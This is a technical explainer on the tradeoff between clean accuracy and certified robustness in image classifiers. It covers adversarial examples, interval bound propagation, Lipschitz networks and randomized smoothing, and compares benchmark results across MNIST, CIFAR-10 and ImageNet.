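# The Robustness–Accuracy Tradeoff in Certifiably Robust Neural Networks

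## What certified accuracy is and how the tradeoff is defined

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. A certifiably robust classifier also provides, for at least some pictures, a mathematical proof that no small change to the picture can alter the label. Networks trained to make such proofs possible label unaltered pictures less accurately than ordinary networks, which offer no such proof. This loss of accuracy is the robustness–accuracy tradeoff.

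The best-known example of the underlying problem is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered it too slightly for a viewer to notice, and GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave the altered copy a different label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a survey that reprints the picture, has the new label as "gibbon". The alteration took one step. For every colour value in the picture, the three researchers computed whether raising it a little would raise or lower the network's loss (the number that training tries to make small). They then moved every value by the same tiny amount, ε = 0.007, in the direction that raised the loss:

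x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

That amount is about one step of brightness in an ordinary 8-bit image file.

Such tiny changes matter because their effects can add up across many inputs. Suppose a single unit sums 3,072 inputs, the number of colour values in a 32 × 32 picture, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.1. If every input moves by 0.0314 in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by 0.0314 × 0.1 × 3,072, or about 9.6. If the same moves have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about 0.17. A network can therefore handle random noise well and still fail on a change designed to cause an error.

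### What counts as a small change

A threat model is the set of changes that a classifier has to withstand, defined by a way of measuring the size of a change and a radius ε, the largest size allowed. Most work on images uses one of two measures. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. Image files store each colour value as one of 256 brightness levels, from 0 to 255, and software usually rescales them to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets every colour value in the image change independently by up to 8 levels. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a change of a given size can be large in a few pixels or small in many. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the example that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 levels in one pixel, 25 levels in a hundred pixels or 8 levels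 in a thousand.

Radii in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are not comparable. On a 32 × 32 colour image, changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, roughly twelve times the usual ℓ2 test radius of 36/255 (0.141) for images of that size. Small radii in either norm also cover few rotations or lighting changes, although a person would consider those changes small too.

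### Four accuracies and their order

Four metrics describe how well a network performs under a given threat model. The table shows an example from De Palma (2026), *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. The values are averages over six training runs on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

| Measure | A test image counts if | Example |
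|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | the network labels the unmodified image correctly | 81.59% |
| Attack accuracy | the label stays correct under a fixed set of attacks | 70.62% |
| Robust accuracy | the label stays correct under every allowed change | unknown |
| Certified accuracy | the label is correct and a program has proved that no allowed change alters it | 64.43% |

Certified accuracy is always at most robust accuracy, which is at most attack accuracy, which is at most clean accuracy. The first inequality holds because an image with a valid proof is robust. The second holds because an image that withstands every allowed change also withstands the few that an attack tries. The third holds because an image that the network mislabels without an attack also counts as a failure under attack. Robust accuracy is the quantity people want, but they can rarely compute it. In the example, it lies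 between 64.43% and 70.62%.

The order holds only for figures that share a network, a radius and a set of test images. In De Palma's comparison on the TinyImageNet benchmark, one network has a higher certified accuracy (32.6%) than attack accuracy (32.30%). The two figures don't conflict, because the certified figure covers the first 500 test images and the attack figure covers a different set.

Attack accuracy overestimates robust accuracy when the attack is weak. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that needs no manual tuning, and tested it on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases it gave a lower figure than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. One reason the original figures were too high is that when a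 network's scores are very large, the gradient that guides the attack rounds to zero. On one such model, dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no predicted label, made the same attack far more effective. AutoAttack is now the customary test, but it still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Certified accuracy instead underestimates robustness, by an amount that depends on the effort spent on proofs. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, ran their verification program for up to 10 minutes per image, tried a method that needs less computation on the unresolved images, and counted the rest as not robust. A faster program or a longer time limit could have raised the figure for the same network. Certified accuracy is also a reliable lower bound only if the certifying software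 is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe a demonstration in which a flawed certifier passed 98.42% of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share.

A certificate proves that a network's label is stable, meaning it stays the same for every nearby image, but not that the label is correct. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. Certified accuracy also requires the label to be correct, which can be checked on test images because their true labels are known. A system in use doesn't have true labels for new images, so its certificates prove only stability.

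### Adversarial training and why it gives no proof

The most direct way to make a network robust is to train it on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its label and E for the average over the data. The inner part looks for the change δ that does the most damage, and the outer part adjusts the weights to make that damage small. For the inner part they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step change from the panda example with smaller steps and, after each step, pulls the image back inside the allowed radius. The training step then uses the attacked image like an ordinary one.

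A small loss does not guarantee robustness, because the inner search does not always find the worst change. The loss has many separate peaks as the input varies, and PGD climbs whichever one it starts near, so training minimizes a number that may be below the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues had reason to think the shortfall was modest. Starting from 100,000 random points around each of several images, they found that the peaks all had similar heights, with no outliers. But they acknowledged that a few much higher peaks could exist where the search had not landed. Gowal and colleagues show such a case on a small network that looked robust. PGD, with 200 steps and 10 random restarts, found no change within ε = 0.1 that made the network misread a handwritten eight, but exhaustive search found one that made it read the eight as a two.

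Most adversarially trained networks are also very hard to verify. De Palma trained one that kept 73.26% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but a modern verifier could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images he tried. The network may well be robust, but those two numbers aren't enough to tell.

### Three routes to a certificate

The most common way to certify robustness to ℓ∞ changes is to train with interval bound propagation (IBP) and then run a complete verifier on the trained network. IBP replaces each input value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε, then computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's output in turn. If the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, no allowed change can alter the predicted label. Gowal and colleagues report that IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network,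 so it can be repeated at every training step.

Suppose a neuron has inputs 0.6 and 0.4, weights 2 and −1, and a constant term of −0.7, and each input can vary by up to ε = 0.1. The midpoint of its weighted sum is 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1, and the half-width, calculated with the absolute values of the weights, is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3. The sum therefore lies between −0.2 and 0.4, and after the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the output lies between 0 and 0.4. These bounds are exact for a single neuron, but they can become loose in the next layer because IBP ignores the fact that neurons share inputs. For example, subtracting this neuron's output from that of an identical copy with the same inputs always gives 0, but IBP gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. This slack builds up over many layers, and on a network trained in the ordinary way the final bounds are usually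 too wide to prove anything.

Training can shrink the slack. The IBP loss is the ordinary loss computed on the most pessimistic scores, with the correct class at its lower bound and all the others at their upper bounds. It is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, and the attack loss used in adversarial training is a lower bound. A mixed loss is meant to fall between the two. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss, where the weight α runs from 0 (pure adversarial training) to 1 (pure IBP). CC-IBP averages the attacked scores with the pessimistic ones before computing the loss, and SABR runs IBP over a small box around the attacked image instead of the whole allowed region.

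Networks trained with a mixed loss often need a complete verifier, which is a stronger proof method than IBP. Most current complete verifiers use branch and bound. When the interval entering a ReLU includes zero, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron passes its input through and one where it returns zero. It bounds each case more tightly and splits again wherever the bounds are inconclusive. Given enough time, it finds a proof or a counterexample. The time can grow exponentially with network size, so researchers set a limit, such as 600 seconds per image in De Palma's experiments.

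A 1-Lipschitz network is certifiable by design because its vector of scores can move no farther, in ℓ2 distance, than its input moves. Designers build every layer to have this property, for example with weight matrices that rotate their input without stretching it. If no layer enlarges a change, the whole network doesn't either. The certified radius is the gap between the top two scores divided by √2, because an input change of length r can lower the top score by r/√2 and at the same time raise the runner-up by r/√2, which closes a gap of √2 · r. A gap of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5/√2 = 0.354, which is above the usual test radius of 0.141. A gap of 0.2 is enough for that test radius. Computing the certified radius takes one ordinary pass through the network and no verifier.

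A large gap doesn't guarantee robustness unless the network also limits how much it stretches changes to its input. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, a ResNet-56, had a gap of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 to the image was enough to close it. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. A 1-Lipschitz network also needs large gaps, because tiny gaps certify only radii too small to be useful. Training therefore uses a loss that rewards a wide gap.

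Randomized smoothing classifies an image by running a network on many copies of it, each with independent Gaussian noise added, and returning the most frequent label. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a label with a strong majority must keep it for all nearby images. The ℓ2 radius within which this holds grows with the size of the majority and with the noise level σ. The method works on a network of any size or design, but the guarantee covers the voting procedure, not the network alone. The true vote shares can't be computed exactly, so the program estimates them from a sample, and the certificate holds with a high probability that the user chooses. More noise allows larger radii but obscures the image. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the clean accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers fell from 67%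 at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

### What the tradeoff is, and where the lost accuracy can go

All these methods have a parameter, such as σ or α, that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a published pair of accuracies describes only one setting. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue for comparing methods by their whole Pareto front, the set of models for which neither accuracy can be raised without lowering the other. A network off the front could improve in one accuracy without losing any of the other, so its low clean accuracy is weak evidence about the tradeoff. The clean accuracy lost to certified training is the gap, at a stated radius and level of certified accuracy, between the clean accuracy on the front and that of a network trained on the same task without a robustness requirement.

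That distance can have four sources, and they call for different remedies.

The data may make the tradeoff unavoidable. If two images from different classes are so close that an allowed change to each can produce the same image, no classifier can be both correct and robust on the pair, regardless of its size or training time.

Requiring robustness may lower accuracy even when the data permit a perfect classifier. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to label clean images, so a network of a given size may have to give up some accuracy to become robust.

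Certified accuracy requires a proof, so an image counts as a failure if the verifier runs out of time, even if the network is robust on it. This favours networks with simple, easily bounded behaviour over networks that fit the data better.

Finally, the training method may achieve less than the other three factors allow. Its loss only approximates the true worst case, and it depends on about a dozen settings that researchers have mostly tuned by hand. When Kaulen and colleagues searched those settings automatically, most of the methods they tested produced networks with both higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy than the published ones, so some of the accuracy lost in earlier papers was due to tuning.

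## Measuring the clean-accuracy cost on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The drop in clean accuracy from certification depends heavily on which ordinary and certified networks are compared. A figure for the drop is therefore usable only if it is reported with both networks, the dataset, the norm, the radius and the certified accuracy gained in return.

### Setting up the measurement

The clean-accuracy cost should be measured for a fixed dataset, norm and radius, because one architecture can have very different costs at different radii. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture on ImageNet for two ℓ2 radii. The network tuned for 36/255 classified 57.0% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 41.0% for the one tuned for a radius of 1. Image size also matters, because a change of fixed ℓ2 length, spread evenly, alters each pixel less in a larger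 image. A change of length 36/255 moves each colour value by about 0.65 of a brightness level in a 32 × 32 colour image, but by only 0.09 of a level in a 224 × 224 image, a common size for ImageNet.

The reference network can be the same architecture trained in the ordinary way, which isolates the effect of the training method, or the best ordinary classifier available, which shows how much accuracy a user gives up by deploying a certified model. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network, with ordinary training and with six certified training methods. The ordinary version correctly classified 99.50% of MNIST, 91.27% of CIFAR-10 and 47.96% of TinyImageNet (64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes).

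The measured loss in clean accuracy can nearly double depending on the reference network. De Palma's CIFAR-10 networks for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 average 81.59% clean accuracy, 9.7 points below the ordinary CNN7. Large networks pretrained on other images exceed 99% on CIFAR-10, and the same certified networks are 17.4 points below a 99% reference.

The reference network should also match the certified network in size and training data. Hu and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network has 512 million parameters, and they trained it with extra images generated by a diffusion model. Its clean accuracy is 92.7%, which is 1.4 points higher than the ordinary CNN7's. Using CNN7 as the reference therefore gives a clean-accuracy cost of −1.4 points, but only because the certified network is much larger and was trained on more data.

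A matched reference is hard to define for 1-Lipschitz networks because the layers enforce the constraint regardless of the training loss, and removing it produces a different architecture. The nearest substitute is an ordinary network of similar size trained on the same images.

Comparisons are more reliable when they report the average and spread of clean, attack and certified accuracy over several training runs of each network. De Palma's averages over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 have 95% confidence intervals of roughly ±0.15 to ±0.3 points, and some improvements reported in earlier papers on this benchmark are no larger. By his count, CC-IBP gained 0.20 points of clean accuracy over its best predecessor, and STAPS, a relative of SABR, gained 0.14 points of certified accuracy, both on single runs. A single run can also overstate a method's accuracy. At 8/255, the first of De Palma's six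 runs certified 35.52% of the test images, while the average was 35.05%.

### One subtraction, worked through

Take CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The version that Mao and colleagues trained with MTL-IBP has 78.82% clean accuracy, 67.69% attack accuracy and 64.41% certified accuracy. The cost is

91.27 − 78.82 = 12.45 percentage points.

The certified network labels 1,245 fewer of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images correctly than the baseline does. Its error rate is 21.18%, about 2.4 times the baseline's 8.73%.

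The other two accuracies describe the 7,882 images that the network still classifies correctly. The verifier proved 6,441 of them robust, and attacks changed the predicted label on 1,113. The remaining 328 withstood the attacks but were not proved robust, so a stronger verifier could raise this network's certified accuracy by at most 3.28 points.

At 8/255, the same method on the same architecture lowers clean accuracy from 91.27% to 54.28%, a drop of 36.99 points, and reaches a certified accuracy of 35.41%. Quadrupling the radius roughly triples the drop in clean accuracy and cuts certified accuracy by almost half.

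### The record for ℓ∞ changes

Certified training of this kind dates from 2018. Kaulen and colleagues credit Wong and Kolter (2018) with the loss that most later methods use in some form, which is computed from a provable lower bound on the gap between the correct class's score and each of the others. In the same year, Gowal and colleagues computed the bound with IBP. Mao and colleagues report that training with tighter bounds than IBP's often produces worse networks, a result that other researchers attribute to a loss surface with jumps and sharp bends.

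Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent. Several of the methods need a word of introduction:

- CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the inner layers and a tighter linear bound for the output.
- SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz architecture for the ℓ∞ norm.
- Exp-IBP is a close relative of MTL-IBP that blends the attack loss and the IBP loss in another way.
- CC-Dist is De Palma's method. It adds to CC-IBP a term that pulls the network's internal features towards those of an adversarially trained "teacher" network.

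| Year | Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IBP | – | – | – | – | – | 15.96 / 6.13 |
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | 98.83 / 97.76 | 98.18 / 92.98 | 71.52 / 53.97 | 46.29 / 33.38 | 25.62 / 17.93 | 16.23 / 8.73 |
| 2021 | IBP, improved training | 98.84 / 97.95 | 97.67 / 93.10 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 25.92 / 17.87 | – |
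| 2022 | SortNet | – | – | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 14.79 / 9.54 |
| 2023 | SABR | 99.23 / 98.22 | 98.75 / 93.40 | 79.24 / 62.84 | 52.38 / 35.13 | 28.85 / 20.46 | – |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP (last column: Exp-IBP) | 99.25 / 98.38 | 98.80 / 93.62 | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 | 37.56 / 26.09 | 22.73 / 13.30 |
| 2025 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 | – |
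| 2026 | CC-Dist, mean of six runs | – | – | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 | 28.62 / 14.12 |
| | *Ordinary CNN7, clean only* | *99.50* | *99.50* | *91.27* | *91.27* | *47.96* | – |

Mao and colleagues collected the 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024 figures for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet from the original papers, and got the 2025 row from their own retraining. The SortNet row, the last column and the 2026 row come from De Palma. Researchers in this field commonly tune on the test images, so the figures in the certified rows are somewhat optimistic.

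On MNIST, certified training now loses almost no clean accuracy. The retuned MTL-IBP network is 0.32 points below the ordinary CNN7 at radius 0.1 and 0.76 points below it at 0.3. About 6% of the images at 0.3 still lack a certificate, and newer methods have hardly reduced that share. Mao and colleagues' best certified accuracy is 93.95%, and their retuned version of plain IBP reaches 93.80%, so equal tuning shrank the newer methods' lead over IBP from 0.52 to 0.15 points. The networks also tend to fail on the same images. There were 452 images, out of 10,000 in the test set, that none of the six networks trained at 0.3 certified. If the networks' failures were independent, there would be almost no such images.

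CIFAR-10 at 2/255 shows the largest early gain. Between the 2021 IBP network and SABR in 2023, clean accuracy rose by more than 12 points and certified accuracy by 10. The gain came with the mixed losses, which constrain the network less than pure IBP training does. Progress has since been slower, with clean accuracy rising 2.4 points and certified accuracy 1.6 points from SABR to CC-Dist. Clean accuracy is lower in the 2025 row because Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy. Their network and De Palma's have nearly the same certified accuracy (64.41% and 64.43%), so their clean accuracies are directly comparable. At that level, the clean-accuracy gap to the ordinary CNN7 fell from 12.45 to 9.68 points in a year.

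Clean accuracy on TinyImageNet has risen faster, from 28.85% in 2023 to 43.86% in 2026. In De Palma's first runs, lowering the weight α on the IBP loss took CC-IBP to 41.28%, against 38.71% for the best 2024 network. Distillation from the teacher then raised it to 43.78%, so each step contributed about half of the gain. The certified network is now only 4.1 points less accurate than the ordinary CNN7, partly because the CNN7 itself mislabels more than half of the images. On downscaled ImageNet, clean accuracy also rose, from 15.96% to 28.62% in eight years, while certified accuracy rose from 6.13% to 14.12%.

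At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP-based training has barely improved certified accuracy, which was 34.97% in 2021 and 35.05% in 2026, though clean accuracy rose by about 6 points to 55.18%. Attacks already break all but 36.40% of the images on De Palma's networks, so even a perfect verifier could add no more than 1.4 points of certified accuracy. After tuning four methods with equal budgets, Kaulen and colleagues also concluded that progress at this radius had stalled. The methods performed similarly across the whole range of tradeoffs, and plain IBP and CROWN-IBP, both several years old, still gave some of the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy when clean accuracy had priority. They recommend that researchers concentrate on larger radii such as this one.

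The exception is SortNet. At 8/255, its 2022 network has nearly the same clean accuracy as CC-Dist (54.84% against 55.18%), and its certified accuracy is 5.3 points higher. De Palma calls the superiority of Lipschitz-based methods on this benchmark well known and suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits there. He also notes that generated training images improve the SortNet result. At 2/255, however, SortNet is almost 14 points behind CC-Dist in clean accuracy and 7.5 points behind in certified accuracy, so the choice of architecture for ℓ∞ robustness depends on the radius.

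### The record for ℓ2 changes, and LipNeXt

For ℓ2 perturbations, networks with a built-in or strongly enforced Lipschitz bound have the best deterministic certification results. The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 for networks trained without generated images. The CIFAR-10 figures come from a compilation by Hu and colleagues. The 2024 and 2025 ImageNet figures come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced BRONet.

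| Year | Network | CIFAR-10 parameters | CIFAR-10 clean / certified | ImageNet parameters | ImageNet clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley Large | 21 million | 74.6 / 61.4 | – | – |
| 2022 | LOT-20 | 18 million | 77.1 / 64.3 | – | – |
| 2023 | SLL X-Large | 236 million | 73.3 / 64.8 | – | – |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 / 69.8 | 98 million | 47.3 / 35.3 |
| 2025 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 / 70.6 | 86 million | 49.3 / 37.6 |
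| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 / 73.2 | 2 billion | 57.0 / 41.2 |

Clean and certified accuracy have both kept rising at ℓ2 36/255, without the plateau seen at ℓ∞ 8/255. But the ℓ2 threat is much weaker, so this difference provides little evidence about which family of methods is better.

LipNeXt's contribution is to scale 1-Lipschitz networks to larger sizes. The weight matrices in these networks are usually orthogonal, so they only rotate or reflect their input. Earlier networks typically stored unconstrained weights and converted them into orthogonal matrices during training, which took considerable computation. Hu and colleagues instead update the orthogonal matrix directly, multiplying it by a small rotation at each training step. Because the rotation is small, a short power series can approximate it with little computation. A correction once per epoch removes the accumulated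 error.

LipNeXt also drops convolutions, the operation most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around at the edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing. These changes allowed training at two billion parameters in a low-precision number format. On machines with eight H100 processors, the largest LipNeXt network takes 17.8 minutes per epoch, and the much smaller BRONet takes 10.5.

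On ImageNet, LipNeXt reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, which are 7.7 and 3.6 points higher than BRONet. ResNet-50, an ordinary network, reaches about 76% clean accuracy, which would put the loss near 19 points. But ResNet-50 has only about 25 million parameters, so an ordinary network of LipNeXt's size would probably be more accurate, making the loss larger.

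These figures aren't directly comparable with the results on 64 × 64 ImageNet, where the best certified accuracy is 14.12%. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every value of a 64 × 64 image by 1/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 0.43, or about three times 36/255. The images are also smaller, and the networks trained on them have far fewer parameters.

### Comparisons that mislead

Most tables list methods by name, so differences in model size are easy to miss. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt with 256 million parameters beats BRONet by 3.4 points of clean accuracy and 2.6 points of certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues also trained a version with 64 million parameters, close to BRONet's 68 million. It has 81.5% clean and 71.2% certified accuracy, which eliminates the clean-accuracy lead and cuts the certified lead to 0.6 points, so most of the improvement at this radius comes from size.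 The smaller version still has a clear advantage at larger radii, for instance 45.9% against 42.5% certified accuracy at 108/255.

The same name can refer to several networks. Hu and colleagues list an ImageNet LiResNet with 51 million parameters, 45.6% clean accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy, while Lai and colleagues list one with 98 million parameters, 47.3% clean accuracy and 35.3% certified accuracy. A new method's gain in clean accuracy looks 1.7 points larger when measured against the smaller network. Architectures can also change within one project. De Palma widened the second-to-last layer of CNN7 from 512 to 1,024 units for downscaled ImageNet, so part of his gain over the 2024 network on that dataset might come from the extra width.

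Training data can also differ between the networks compared. Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt gains 3% on ImageNet at 36/255 over networks trained on ImageNet alone. Lai and colleagues also trained BRONet with two million generated images and reached 52.3% clean and 40.7% certified accuracy. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only 0.5 points higher than that network's. This comparison understates the benefit of LipNeXt's architecture, because LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, but the 0.5-point lead is the better measure of how far the state of the art moved.

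Certified accuracy on a few hundred images can differ greatly from the figure for the full test set. De Palma's comparison of students with teachers uses only the first 500 test images. His downscaled ImageNet network certified 5.6% of those images, but 13.96% of all 50,000. For a random sample of 500, the 95% margin of error around 14% would be about 3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 8. If the files are in class order, the first 500 would cover just ten of the 1,000 classes. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy was higher on the first 500 images (32.6%) than on the full set (27.88%). The comparison between student and teacher is still fair because both were evaluated on the same images, but neither figure is comparable with full-set results. When verifying the whole test set takes too long, a random sample with its margin of error is much safer than the first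 few hundred files.

Smaller samples give even less reliable estimates. Mao and colleagues reported approximately zero certified accuracy for their adversarially trained networks after the verifier failed on the first ten images. That may well be wrong for TinyImageNet, where De Palma's adversarially trained network, with similar clean and attack accuracy, had a certified accuracy of 17.4% on 500 images. If the true rate were 17.4%, the verifier would fail on all of ten random images about 15% of the time.

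Papers also set different time limits for the verifier. De Palma allowed 600 seconds per image, Mao and colleagues allowed 1,000, and the 2024 paper that introduced MTL-IBP allowed 1,800. De Palma's shorter limit puts his own method at a disadvantage, so it can't explain his gains. The limit probably has little effect. Kaulen and colleagues cut it from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 and obtained the same Pareto fronts, while the verification time for their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. On TinyImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds. But they tested networks with strong IBP training, which are easy to verify. Networks closer to adversarial training may depend more on the limit. De Palma estimates that verifying CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 takes about 30 hours, compared with 20 for CC-IBP, so a tight limit could hide some of the benefit of distillation.

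The choice of verifier can matter more than its time limit. De Palma also applied CC-Dist to PreActResNet18, a deeper architecture that his complete verifier didn't support, so he used a faster, incomplete one. At 2/255, PreActResNet18 reached 74.01% clean and 53.63% certified accuracy, against 81.55% and 64.60% for CNN7. The verifier doesn't affect the drop in clean accuracy, because clean accuracy is measured without it. The 11-point drop in certified accuracy reflects both the change of architecture and the weaker verifier, and these results don't show how much each contributed.

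Quoted results are worth checking against the original tables. De Palma's summary of the literature, citing Mao and colleagues, gives CROWN-IBP 67.60% clean and 53.97% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In Mao and colleagues' table, the original network had 71.52% clean and 53.97% certified accuracy, and the retuned one had 67.60% and 57.11%. The summary combines the retuned network's clean accuracy with the original network's certified accuracy, which makes CROWN-IBP look worse than either network.

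## Separating the cost of robustness from the cost of certification

Adversarially trained networks resist attacks but rarely come with proofs of robustness, so comparing them with certified networks splits the clean accuracy lost to certified training into two parts. The comparison uses one architecture, dataset and radius, and trains the network three times, with ordinary, adversarial and certified training. The drop in clean accuracy from the ordinary to the adversarially trained network is the cost of robustness, and the further drop to the certified network is the cost of certification.

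### The three-way comparison on CNN7

For each benchmark, De Palma trained two of the three CNN7s, a certified student and the adversarially trained teacher that helped to train it. The ordinary one comes from Mao and colleagues. In the table, the teacher and student columns give clean, attack and certified accuracy in percent, and the costs are in percentage points. The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images.

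| Benchmark | Ordinary | Teacher | Student | Cost of robustness | Cost of certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.23 / 73.26 / 1.2 | 81.55 / 70.71 / 64.4 | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.16 / 41.62 / 0.0 | 55.13 / 36.80 / 35.8 | 13.1 | 23.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 47.18 / 34.17 / 17.4 | 43.78 / 32.30 / 32.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, 1/255 | – | 40.30 / 25.34 / 0.0 | 28.17 / 17.87 / 5.6 | – | 12.1 |

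Certification reduces accuracy more than robustness does in every setting where the table has the data to separate the two. It accounts for 69% of the total accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 64% at 8/255 and 81% on TinyImageNet. Mao and colleagues did not train an ordinary CNN7 on downscaled ImageNet, so the accuracy lost to robustness there is unknown.

The ordinary network and De Palma's networks come from different code, which could distort the split. Mao and colleagues trained all three kinds of network in one codebase, so their figures provide a check. With their PGD-trained and MTL-IBP networks, the costs of robustness and certification are 2.6 and 9.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 12.6 and 24.4 at 8/255, 1.2 and 10.8 on TinyImageNet, and 0.07 and 0.69 on MNIST at 0.3. Their cost of robustness agrees with the table's to within 0.6 points on the three benchmarks that both cover.

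Estimates of the cost of certification agree less closely. On TinyImageNet the cost is 10.8 points with MTL-IBP and 3.4 with De Palma's student, although the two certified networks have almost the same certified accuracy on the full test set (27.73% and 27.88%). The cost of certification therefore depends on the training method as well as the task.

The split also depends on which adversarially trained network is used as the intermediate point. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) lists two such CNN7s for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first has 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% accuracy under attack, and the second has 78.95% and 42.48%. (The paper calls the second a PGD teacher, but that network's figures match those that Mao and colleagues report for EDAC, a refined form of adversarial training.) The paper's certified student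 has 53.69% clean accuracy. With the first network as the intermediate point, robustness accounts for 17.7 points of the lost clean accuracy and certification for 19.9. With the second, robustness accounts for 12.3 points and certification for 25.3.

The more accurate network is the better reference, because it is also at least as robust under attack. A poorly trained reference network overstates the accuracy lost to robustness and understates the accuracy lost to certification. De Palma's teachers may have this problem to a small degree, since he selected them by how well their students performed.

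### The cost of adversarial training in larger networks

CNN7 is small, so its cost of robustness may not be typical. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures the same quantity for 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks adversarially trained classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It subtracts each model's clean accuracy from that of several ordinary classifiers. The table gives the average loss in percentage points relative to the best published ordinary classifier, an ordinary network matched by architecture, and exact architecture matches only.

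| Threat model | Models | Against the best | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30) |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those of CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The matched columns are closest to the three-way test.

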